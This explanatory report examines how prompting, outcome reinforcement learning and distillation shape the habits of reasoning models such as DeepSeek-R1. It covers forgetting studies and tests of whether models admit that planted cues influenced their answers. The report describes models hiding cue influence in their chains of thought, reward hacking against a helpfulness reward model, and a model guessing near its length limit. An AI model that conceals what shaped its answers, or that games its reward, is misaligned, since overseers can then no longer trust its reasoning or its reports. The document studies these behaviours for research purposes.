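# Does the way a language model acquires reasoning change which dispositions it inherits?

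## What are the ways to make a model reason, and what could it inherit from them?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually build such a model in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions, since both patterns occur on the web. During post-training, the developers adjust the weights again so that the model answers questions, follows instructions, declines some requests and, in most recent models, reasons before it answers.

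A *chain of thought* is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. In a mathematics problem it might set up an equation, solve it, doubt the result and try another route. Each new token depends on the tokens before it, so an intermediate result, once written down, is available to every later step. Long chains go with much better results on hard problems. On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% and wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on average. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not reason at length, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. (The two models differ in plenty of other ways, so length alone does not account for the gap.)

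Developers have three main ways to get a chain of thought out of a model. They can ask for one in the prompt, reward the model for correct answers and let the reasoning develop on its own, or train it to reproduce reasoning that another model wrote. The resulting texts can look much alike, but the three methods could still leave a model with different habits, for instance in how readily it follows a hint or agrees with a mistaken user. To investigate this, one needs to know who writes the reasoning text in each method and what the training scores.

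DeepSeek-R1 is a good running example because its developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, used all three methods in one project. Newer models have long since surpassed it, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training in unusual detail, and researchers still run experiments on the model and others derived from it.

### Prompted reasoning

*Prompted reasoning* is a chain of thought that the user gets from a model through the prompt, without changing the weights. An instruction such as "Let's think step by step" is often enough. The prompt can also contain a few worked examples. DeepSeek used this method to get short, tidy reasoning for trivial sums from DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary chat model. The prompt contained worked solutions to 5 + 4 and 1 + 2, followed by the new question.

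When a model is prompted to reason, it writes the reasoning itself and nothing scores it, so any habits in the chain of thought were already in the weights. Those habits may not all come from the base model, though, because the prompted model is usually a chat model that has already been through post-training. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, point out that developers have mostly trained such models with a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people will prefer, and that this network rates the entire output, including the reasoning.

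### Outcome RL

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces responses, a reward function scores each one, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. A variant called *outcome RL* rewards a correct final answer and does not score the reasoning text. DeepSeek applied outcome RL directly to its 671-billion-parameter base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1.

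In one training step, DeepSeek gave the model 32 questions with checkable answers in mathematics, coding or logic. It used a fixed template to instruct the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The model wrote 16 *rollouts*, or complete responses including the reasoning, for each question. A rule-based check then compared each final answer with the reference or ran the code against test cases. In mathematics, an answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise. A second reward, weighted equally, depended on whether the tags were in place, regardless of the text between them.

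The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), turns these rewards into an *advantage* for each rollout by comparing it with the other rollouts for the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose all 16 rollouts use the tags properly, so the format reward cancels out, and 4 of them reach the right answer. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the correct rollouts more likely, including all of their reasoning, and the wrong ones less likely. A lucky guess with muddled reasoning gets the same +1.73 as a clean derivation. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. This is why outcome RL works poorly on a model that cannot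 yet solve any of its training problems.

Two devices limit how far the model moves during training. A clip caps the effect of any single update, and a penalty on *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one model's output distribution differs from another's, discourages the model from moving away from a reference copy. The penalty constrained R1-Zero only loosely, because DeepSeek gave it a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

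Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. By DeepSeek's count, the model also came to use five to seven times as many words that signal second thoughts, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", although no part of the reward was for using them. One such word, "wait", was nearly absent early in training and became frequent after about step 8,000.

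### Trace distillation

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given example responses token by token. When the examples are reasoning text from another model, the procedure is *trace distillation*. The model that wrote the text is the *teacher* and the model in training is the *student*. For a question $x$ and a teacher response with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the student minimises

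$$L = -\sum_t \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The loss is high wherever the student gave a low probability to the token that the teacher wrote. It includes every token of the reasoning, even the "wait"s and the turns of phrase. The examples in DeepSeek's distillation set average 5,355 tokens, so a typical example gives the student several thousand targets, while outcome RL gives it a single number for the whole response. The student writes nothing during this training, so it has no answers to check.

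DeepSeek assembled that set while developing R1, the successor to R1-Zero. R1-Zero reasoned well but was hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. DeepSeek therefore collected several thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had human annotators and a language model rewrite them in a conversational first-person style, and fine-tuned the base model on them. It then trained the model with RL for correct answers, adding a reward for keeping to one language. The resulting checkpoint wrote solutions to a large collection of problems, and DeepSeek kept the roughly 600,000 that were correct and readable. It added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks, largely using the pipeline it had built for DeepSeek-V3.

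DeepSeek fine-tuned its own base model on these roughly 800,000 samples and then ran a last stage of RL, which produced R1. It also fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on the same data. These students received only SFT, for two to three passes over the data. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of RL, it scored 47.0%. The two versions started from the same weights, but they differed in training data as well as method, and DeepSeek compared only their skill.

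R1's students were trained on reasoning traces that date from before R1's last RL stage, so they never imitated the finished model. That stage used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness alongside the correctness rules. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* version of the work, gives scores after each stage. The last stage raised R1's score from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a judge model picks the better of two responses, while its AIME score barely changed, from 78.1% to 79.8%. A habit that R1 acquired from the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards could not have reached the students through those traces.

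### Why a model's label often hides its history

By the account above, DeepSeek made R1, which is commonly called an RL model, by fine-tuning a base model on written traces and then training it with RL for 1,700 further steps. The traces came from a model that had also been through SFT and RL. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, describe this loop as common practice. Instead of deploying the RL-trained model, developers often use it to write traces for training smaller students or for retraining its own original checkpoint. They often have another model clean up the traces first.

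By 2026 the mixtures had become more complex. One addition was *on-policy distillation*, which *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) calls a standard stage for small models. The student generates the rollouts, as in RL, and the teacher supplies a target for every token, as in distillation. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model that starts from a distilled base and then gets SFT, on-policy distillation and RL. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists SFT, then RL across several domains, then twelve specialist models trained with both SFT and RL, and finally on-policy distillation to merge the twelve into one. A habit in the released model could have come from any of these stages.

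Labels for training methods can be misleading in research too. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) sorts reasoning models into three groups: SFT on reasoning traces, RL, and distillation from a stronger teacher. Qwen3-4B is one of three models in the RL group. But according to *Beyond Compression* (2026), which cites Qwen's technical report, Qwen3 models of that size were distilled, first on fixed teacher text and then on-policy, and only the flagship models went through the full sequence of SFT and RL. If so, the RL label fits Qwen3-4B's teachers better than it fits Qwen3-4B. The SFT and distillation groups are also hard to separate. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) notes that SFT on a teacher's traces is a kind of distillation, and the distillation group in Kini and colleagues' paper consists of DeepSeek's students, which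 received only SFT.

The table sets out the methods in their pure forms.

| Method | Who writes the reasoning text | What the training scores | Where a habit could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted reasoning | The model, with fixed weights | Nothing | The model as it stood |
| Outcome RL | The model, in its own rollouts | The final answer, sometimes the format | The starting model and the reward |
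| Trace distillation | The teacher | The student's probability for each teacher token | The student's starting model, the teacher, and the rewards that shaped the teacher |
| On-policy distillation | The student | Each student token, against the teacher's probabilities | The same as for trace distillation |

### Dispositions and their three sources

A *disposition* is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts, and researchers measure it as a rate. A single answer in which a model defers to a user's wrong opinion is weak evidence of a disposition. If the model defers on 40 of 100 such questions and a sibling model does so on 10, the two models differ in disposition. Disposition is distinct from skill, since two models can solve the same share of AIME problems and still differ widely in how they treat a user's opinion.

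A disposition can come from the base model, from a teacher or from a reward. R1's development includes an example of each, and these examples also show how the sources mix.

R1-Zero's mixing of languages goes back, in DeepSeek's view, to the base model, whose pretraining text was mostly Chinese and English. The correctness reward gave it no reason to stop. DeepSeek then tested the effect of a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. The test used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Without the extra reward, its consistency of language decayed as RL went on; with it, consistency held steady, at a slight cost in coding performance. So the base model supplied the raw material for the habit, and the reward settled whether it grew. (A reward of this kind scores the reasoning text, which means that the RL in R1's own pipeline was not pure outcome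 RL.)

The pronouns in R1's reasoning came from example text. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek deliberately put that voice into the rewritten examples because users liked it, and acknowledged that it could lead users to trust the model more than they should. The sample traces DeepSeek printed from the 800,000 examples have the same voice, so the students imitated it too. This trait is easy to see in the text, but others may not be. In *subliminal learning*, a student acquires a teacher's trait from text that has no meaningful connection to that trait.

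Rewards can also produce unintended habits. When DeepSeek trained against its helpfulness reward model for too long, the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming fell. The model had learned ways to raise its score without giving better answers. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of the final stage.

Even the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had in a loose sense already learned from a teacher model. DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately add synthetic data to pretraining, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To check whether this mattered, DeepSeek ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before the first public reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. RL can evidently produce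 long reasoning without earlier exposure to a reasoning model's answers, but this result does not show where R1-Zero's particular habits came from.

To trace a disposition to one source, a researcher has to vary that source and hold the others still. The DeepSeek family permits some comparisons of this sort:

- R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, in the strict sense that both started from the same weights. They differ in nearly everything after that.
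- The Qwen and Llama students learned from the same text but started from different weights. If they differ in a habit, the starting model is the first suspect.
- The 70-billion-parameter Llama student started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. A comparison of the two isolates what DeepSeek's data and the extra fine-tuning did. It cannot show which of the student's habits go back to pretraining.

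### Being moved by a cue and admitting it

Research on these dispositions often uses tests that add a *cue* to a question. A cue points to an answer without being a reason for it, and some papers call it a hint. Chua and Evans, for example, added a line to multiple-choice questions saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They ran each question with and without the cue. A model that answers A without the cue and B with it has switched to the cued answer.

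A second model then judges the chain of thought behind each switched answer. To meet Chua and Evans's strict standard, the text must convey that the model would have chosen differently without the professor's opinion, not just repeat that opinion.

This gives two rates, which measure different things:

$$\text{influence rate} = \frac{\text{answers that switch to the cued option}}{\text{cued questions}}$$

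$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose chain of thought admits the cue's effect}}{\text{answers that switch to the cued option}}$$

Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 cued questions. The model switches to the cued answer on 30 of them, and in 12 of those 30 the chain of thought includes an acknowledgement that the cue made the difference. The influence rate is 30/100, or 30%, and the acknowledgement rate is 12/30, or 40%. Many papers call the acknowledgement rate *faithfulness*, though it covers only the planted cue and not the other things that may have shaped the answer.

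The two rates can change independently, and either one alone can mislead. A second model might switch on only 10 of the 100 questions and admit the cue in 2 of them. Its acknowledgement rate would be 20%, half that of the first model, but it would have switched without admitting the cue on only 8 questions, against 18 for the first model. The acknowledgement rate may matter most to someone who wants to catch hidden influence by reading chains of thought, but a reader who only wants correct answers will look at the influence rate.

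Both figures are noisy. Chua and Evans found that models change their answers on about 1% to 5% of questions because of randomness or small differences in wording. If 3 of the 30 switches in the example were such accidental changes, the cue changed 27 answers, and the 12 admissions are 44% of those. The correction is small when the influence rate is 30%, but when it is 6%, accidental changes could account for half the switches or more. Chua and Evans also found that rewording the judge's instructions raised or lowered the acknowledgement rates for all models together, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies that used different judges.

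## Why might the training method matter at all?

Outcome RL and trace distillation can both produce a model that reasons at length and usually answers correctly. But they optimise different quantities, and simple algebra shows which habits each should strengthen, weaken or leave unchanged.

### The two objectives

For trace distillation, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, split the average loss into two parts. With the teacher as the source of the training text, the identity reads:

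$$\text{average loss} = \mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student}) + H(\text{teacher}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the teacher's text, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Training the student doesn't change $H$, so it can lower the loss only by lowering the KL divergence. That divergence reaches zero only when the student gives every possible response the same probability as the teacher. A sound method of proof, a habit of writing "wait" and a tendency to defer to professors all shape the teacher's probabilities, so training pushes the student to copy all three.

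Outcome RL with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from a reference model, usually the model as it was before RL. The ideal solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for a *policy*, a model's probabilities over responses, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct rollout against a wrong one by $e^2$, or about 7.4. It multiplies the probabilities of all correct rollouts by the same factor, so if one was three times as likely as another before training, it still is afterwards. A rollout that has zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability after training.

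Researchers call outcome RL *on-policy* because the model trains on its own fresh rollouts, and trace distillation *off-policy* because the student trains on a teacher's text, which stays fixed as the student changes. Prompted reasoning involves no training, so a prompt can bring out or suppress a habit only in the conversation where it is used.

### A habit in one rollout out of ten

Suppose a model checks its result by a second method in 10% of its rollouts, and its answers are correct 75% of the time when it checks and 40% of the time when it doesn't. A crude form of outcome RL is to sample many rollouts, keep the correct ones, retrain the model on them and repeat. Of every 1,000 rollouts, 100 include the check and 75 of those are correct, while 900 don't include it and 360 of those are correct. The check therefore appears in 75 of the 435 kept rollouts, or about 17%.

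Each further round multiplies the odds of the habit by 0.75/0.40, or 1.875. After five rounds the share is about 72%. If the habit made no difference to correctness, the multiplier would be 1 and the share would stay at 10%.

Now suppose the same model is instead trained on traces from a teacher that shows the habit in 40% of them. The student moves towards 40% whether or not the habit helps. If the developers first discard the teacher's incorrect traces, as DeepSeek did, the target for a helpful habit becomes 56%, assuming the teacher has the same success rates.

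| Effect of the habit on correctness | RL-style filtering, 1 round | 5 rounds | Distillation, all traces | Distillation, correct traces only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps (75% correct with it, 40% without) | 17% | 72% | 40% | 56% |
| None | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Harms (40% with it, 75% without) | 6% | under 1% | 40% | 26% |

The middle row matters most for dispositions such as tone, political leaning or deference, which often don't affect whether a mathematics answer is right. In this idealised picture, outcome RL leaves these dispositions unchanged, while distillation copies them. The bottom row shows that filtering for correctness reduces a harmful habit in the training text but doesn't remove it, and a student that began at 10% would still end up with more of it.

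### What the arithmetic leaves out

The 72% figure assumes that the model carries the habit over to new questions on which its success rates are still 75% and 40%. If it instead trained on a single question and fitted the kept rollouts perfectly, it would answer correctly every time after one round, so the next filter would discard nothing and the habit would stop at 17%. Under the KL formula, the habit on a single question reaches 13% when $\beta$ is 1 and approaches the same 17% ceiling as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. Real training, with thousands of questions, presumably falls between these cases.

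Limited data adds randomness. If a round keeps only 100 rollouts and the habit is neutral, usually between 4 and 16 of them will show it, and the next round starts from that rate.

Gradient updates also have side effects, because all of a model's behaviours depend on the same weights, and these effects can be large. In a control run from *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on a family of counting puzzles with a reward decided by a coin flip. By the formula, a reward unrelated to the response should change nothing on average, yet accuracy fell from 67.3% to 47.7%. This was a single run, but it is reason enough not to assume that a habit will stay the same just because the reward doesn't depend on it.

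Chaudhry's main experiment tested how well "keep the correct rollouts and retrain" approximates real RL. On the same 73 training prompts, one round of filtering left test accuracy at 66.9%, about where it began. Three rounds, each sampling from the latest model, reached 70.1%. GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, reached 77.8%. It drew fresh rollouts at each of 300 steps and also learned from the failures, which filtering discards. The example above therefore correctly shows the direction in which RL pushes a model, but is a poor guide to how quickly the model changes.

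### Does on-policy training move a model less?

If RL mostly reweights what a model already does, it should disturb the rest of the model's behaviour less than imitation does. Several groups have tested this by measuring *forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities during training on a new task. These tests measure skills, but a method that erodes unrelated skills could plausibly change unrelated dispositions too.

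In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using both RL and SFT with many hyperparameter settings for each. At equal performance on the new task, the RL models kept far more of their old abilities than the SFT models did, even though the RL runs had no KL penalty. They argue that many policies solve a task equally well and that on-policy training tends to find the one closest to the starting model, whereas SFT can end up far from it, depending on the examples. They proved a version of the claim about on-policy training under simplified conditions.

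Shenfeld and colleagues examined the idea further in a toy problem, where a small network had to label images of digits as odd or even and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. The amount of forgetting closely tracked the KL divergence from the original network, whichever training method was used ($R^2 = 0.96$, compared with 0.71 in the language models). When they chose SFT labels as close as possible to the original network's preferences, SFT forgot even less than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL. In this setting, the content of the training examples mattered more than the algorithm.

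Chen and colleagues found the same gap in larger models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised its score on the game by 25.5 points but lowered its average score on other tests, including two of safety behaviour, by 36.4 points. GRPO raised the game score by 60.4 points without lowering that average. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their runs. SFT on the model's own correct answers still caused heavy forgetting when they sampled the answers once at the start, but much less when they sampled new ones before each training pass. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues compared GRPO and SFT on the same model and mathematics problems, and found that SFT changed the weights more and did more damage to other abilities. They suspected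 that changes in particular layers caused the damage, but freezing parts of the model gave inconclusive results.

These comparisons changed several things at once, because RL and SFT differ in who writes the training text, what is scored and, often, how large the updates are. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) separated these factors by using distillation throughout. In the main experiments, a Llama-3.1-8B teacher supplied the targets for a 1-billion-parameter student, and either the teacher or the student wrote the text. Scores on unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower of two learning rates, but fell by 11 to 14 points when the rate was five times higher. At both rates, it made little difference which model wrote the text.

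That result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that on-policy training protects a model. The students were small and most of the traces were about 100 tokens long, so on-policy text may matter more for long chains of thought. Other work also complicates the rule. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can train on its own rollouts and still drift further than necessary if a teacher sets the target for each token. In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found almost identical drift after SFT and on-policy distillation, but the SFT model retained 83% of its earlier performance and the distilled model retained 95%. Chen and colleagues also report that KL divergence did not always predict forgetting in their runs.

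KL divergence does put a limit on how far a disposition can move. A theorem in *TMS* (2026) covers any score between 0 and 1, which could be whether a response shows a given habit:

$$|\text{change in rate}| \;\le\; \text{average over prompts of } \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{new model}\,\|\,\text{base model})}$$

If the divergence is 0.02 on every test prompt, the rate can change by at most 20 percentage points. This bound is often uninformative for reasoning models, because the divergence adds up over the response. At 0.001 per token, a chain of 5,000 tokens has a divergence of 5, which puts the bound above 100 points. The divergence must also be measured on prompts that test the disposition, such as those used to measure trustworthiness. A small shift on algebra problems does not guarantee a small shift on prompts in which a user states an opinion.

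### A teacher that reasons in Spanish

Piskorz and colleagues also tested whether a habit transfers. They instructed a 3-billion-parameter Qwen teacher to respond only in Spanish, distilled it into a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student on science questions, and measured how often the student answered in Spanish. They varied the source of the training text and the direction of the KL divergence. *Forward* KL, the usual direction in distillation, penalises the student for giving a low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. *Reverse* KL penalises it for giving a high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

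The student switched almost completely to Spanish in three of the four combinations, but not when it was trained on its own text with reverse KL. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that when a response has begun in English, the teacher still gives a reasonable probability to continuing in English despite its instruction, so the student can score well without switching to Spanish. Ordinary trace distillation, which uses the teacher's text and forward KL, did transfer the habit, as the worked example would predict. However, the use of Spanish is very easy to see in the text. For subliminal learning, where the text does not show the trait, the main theorem depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights.

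### Skill: reweighting or new knowledge?

The formula for outcome RL implies that training should make a model more reliable on problems it can sometimes solve and do little for problems it never solves. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tested this with 256 attempts per problem, measuring both *accuracy*, the share of attempts that succeed, and *capability*, the share of problems solved at least once. On 500 competition-style mathematics problems, RL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from about 62% to 75%, while capability stayed at 97%. Chaudhry found the same pattern on the counting puzzles, where capability over 64 attempts was 98.0% for the base model and 95.7% to 96.7% after GRPO.

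Distillation can expand a model's capability, but Kim and colleagues attributed this gain to the teacher's knowledge. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student solved 70.0% of the 2025 AIME problems at least once, against 56.7% for its base model. Kim and colleagues then trained a second student from the same base on traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, using only questions that the base model already solved occasionally. This student's accuracy on the 500 problems rose from 60% to 68%, but its capability did not grow, and it did worse on the hardest questions. Of 18 problems that the base model had solved in one to four of its 256 attempts, this student failed to solve 7 even once, compared with 3 for the model trained with RL and 2 for DeepSeek's student.

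So part of the apparent difference between RL and distillation comes from the teacher's knowledge. Kim and colleagues call the usual comparison "apples-to-oranges" for this reason. The same caution applies to dispositions, where a student may differ from an RL-trained model because of its particular teacher.

They also trained the base model on its own correct answers, which raised test accuracy by only 0.8 points. Training the base model on the RL model's correct answers instead raised accuracy by 11.6 points, to the RL model's level. They conclude that RL produced good responses that were absent from the base model's output. "Absent" may be too strong, since repeated reweighting can also make a very rare kind of response common. Either way, the result agrees with the toy experiment in *RL's Razor* that imitating an RL-trained model's text can reproduce much of what RL did.

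### Style and quirks

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, compared distillation and RL on one base model, Qwen2.5-32B. For distillation, they had DeepSeek-R1 write one solution to each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, then fine-tuned the base model on all the solutions, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. For RL, they used three public models that other groups had trained from the same base on 8,000 to 57,000 problems. The distilled model solved 61.2% of AIME 2024, the RL models between 27.3% and 50.6%, and the base model 16.8%.

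The student's prose closely resembled R1's, with frequent use of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". The main RL model that Hu and colleagues analysed almost never used these words and wrote in the same orderly, step-by-step style as its base model. This difference fits the training objectives well, because the student had a target for every word and the RL models had none. R1-Zero's use of such words rose several-fold under RL. That also fits if its much larger base model already wrote them often enough for the reward to act on, but Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

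The student imitated more than vocabulary. When Hu and colleagues blocked it from producing the characteristic words, its AIME 2024 score fell to 50.3%, still level with the best RL model. Its output still changed course and expressed doubt about its results in other words, and in one example it switched to Chinese.

The RL models' quirks came instead from unintended effects of the training set-up. A reward that ignores style can still create habits. DAPO-32B, for example, had trained only on problems with whole-number answers, and on a test problem it derived the fraction 3/56 but gave an integer as its final answer. Another model sometimes broke off mid-sentence and guessed when its reasoning neared the maximum length used in training, where a lucky guess would have earned a reward.

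### Inside a distilled model

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) looked for traces of distillation in the models' internal activity. They used a *crosscoder*, a tool that describes the activity of two models with a shared dictionary of features and shows how strongly each feature is represented in each model. They applied it to three of DeepSeek's Qwen students, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and to the base models from which those students were trained.

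The student and base models shared most of the 32,768 features. A small number belonged mainly to the student, including some that were active when it expressed doubt about a step or checked a calculation. Amplifying one self-reflection feature lengthened a student's answer about the next number in the sequence 1, 2, 3 from 289 words to 970. Switching off groups of such features made words like "wait" and "therefore" less likely in the students but had little effect on the base models. Some of that contrast follows from the design, because Baek and Tegmark switched off only features that were already stronger in the student.

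The shared dictionary suggests that the students kept most of the base model's internal mechanisms and gained a modest set of reasoning features. Baek and Tegmark did not examine an RL-trained model from the same base, so the new features could come from distillation in particular or from learning to reason at length by any method.

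## Do prompted and RL-trained models respond differently to a cue in the question?

The usual test comes from work on prompted reasoning. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and other chat models hard multiple-choice tasks with cues pointing to an answer. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the right answer to every worked example was option (A). The cues shifted the models' answers substantially. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), a critique of treating chains of thought as explanations, gives 36% as the largest effect. The models almost never mentioned the cues and instead argued for the cued option as if they had chosen it on its merits.

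Those models had not been trained with outcome RL. Developers released the first RL-trained reasoning models in the second half of 2024, and tests of how these models respond to cues followed in early 2025.

### Three pairs of models and seven cues

Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with three non-reasoning relatives:

- DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model.
- Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Gemini 2.0 Flash probably share one too, though Google has not confirmed it.
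- Alibaba trained QwQ-32B-Preview from its Qwen2.5 models. Its partner in the comparison, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, has more than twice as many parameters.

The study also included four chat models with no reasoning counterpart: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", so the non-reasoning models also wrote a chain of thought. The study therefore compares prompted reasoning with reasoning learned in training.

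The questions came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. GPT-4o judged each switched response by the strict standard described earlier and had to quote the relevant passages before deciding.

The acknowledgement rates, in percent, were:

| Cue | QwQ | Gemini Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best of 7 non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours the option | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
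| A black square marks the right answer in the examples, and the cued option | 17 | 35 | 25 | 4 |
| The same with a white square | 14 | 32 | 22 | 3 |
| A long argument for the option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| The same question appears earlier with a wrong label | 14 | 49 | 25 | 2 |
| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

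On the first five cues, every reasoning model admitted the cue's influence more often than every non-reasoning model did. In one response to the black-squares cue, for example, the Gemini reasoning model wrote that its own calculation gave A but that it needed to select the marked option. On the last cue, where a user expresses doubt, almost no model ever admitted that the doubt had changed its answer. Chua and Evans suspect that post-training makes some influences more acceptable to mention than others.

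A model that attributed every answer to the cue would get a perfect acknowledgement rate, so Chua and Evans also checked for false admissions by including questions where the cue pointed to the answer the model gave without it. When R1 attributed its answer to the professor, it had actually switched answers 63% of the time. The figure was 24% for the Gemini reasoning model, which makes its 68% in the table less impressive. On F1, the harmonic mean of the two measures, R1 still led DeepSeek-V3 by 61 to 12, but the Gemini reasoning model led its counterpart by only 36 to 22.

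The reasoning models also wrote more. R1's median response to the professor cue was 3,394 characters long, compared with 1,619 for DeepSeek-V3, so R1 had more room to mention the professor. But telling the non-reasoning models to include all relevant factors did not significantly increase how often they admitted the cue's influence.

### Do reward models discourage the admission?

Chua and Evans's explanation involves the reward models used to train chat models, which rate the reasoning along with the answer. A reward model may well give a lower score to reasoning such as "I would have said A, but the professor chose B" because it seems confused. Outcome RL does not penalise admitting the cue's influence. It might even encourage such admissions indirectly, if writing down every relevant consideration helps a model weigh them and answer correctly.

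To test the first half of this account, Chua and Evans sampled each reasoning model up to ten more times on questions where it had switched its answer. They looked for pairs of responses that gave the same answer, where only one admitted the cue. GPT-4o, standing in for a reward model, rated each response from 0 to 10 for how well it followed instructions. A rule that checks only the answer would score the two equally, but GPT-4o usually preferred the response that hid the cue. It did so in 63% to 71% of decided pairs according to the paper's overall figures, and in 65% to 100% according to its figures for single cues. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, though both show the same preference. A preference for shorter responses would have a similar effect, since the shorter response was the one without the admission 69% to 82% of the time, depending on the model.

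This evidence is indirect. No model was trained on GPT-4o's ratings, and the responses came from reasoning models, while the explanation concerns how training changes chat models. R1's last stage of RL also included preference rewards, yet R1 still acknowledged the professor 59% of the time. Those rewards may have been applied too briefly to matter, but the experiment can't establish that.

In the same paper, DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama student acknowledged the professor cue in 48% of its switched answers, compared with about 8% for its starting model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A model can evidently learn most of this habit by imitation, without outcome RL of its own. The transfer was uneven, since the student acknowledged the black squares only 9% of the time, while R1 did so 25% of the time, and smaller students tended to do worse.

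### Twelve reasoning models and six cues

A year later, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to twelve open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. The models came from nine developers or model families and ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Young used 300 questions from MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a cue and once with each of six cues, for a total of 41,832 runs. The cue types came from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, but Young worded several of them more explicitly. Every cue pointed to a wrong answer.

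Averaged over the six cues, the influence rate ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. R1 had the second-highest rate, at 41.2%. Acknowledgement rates, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

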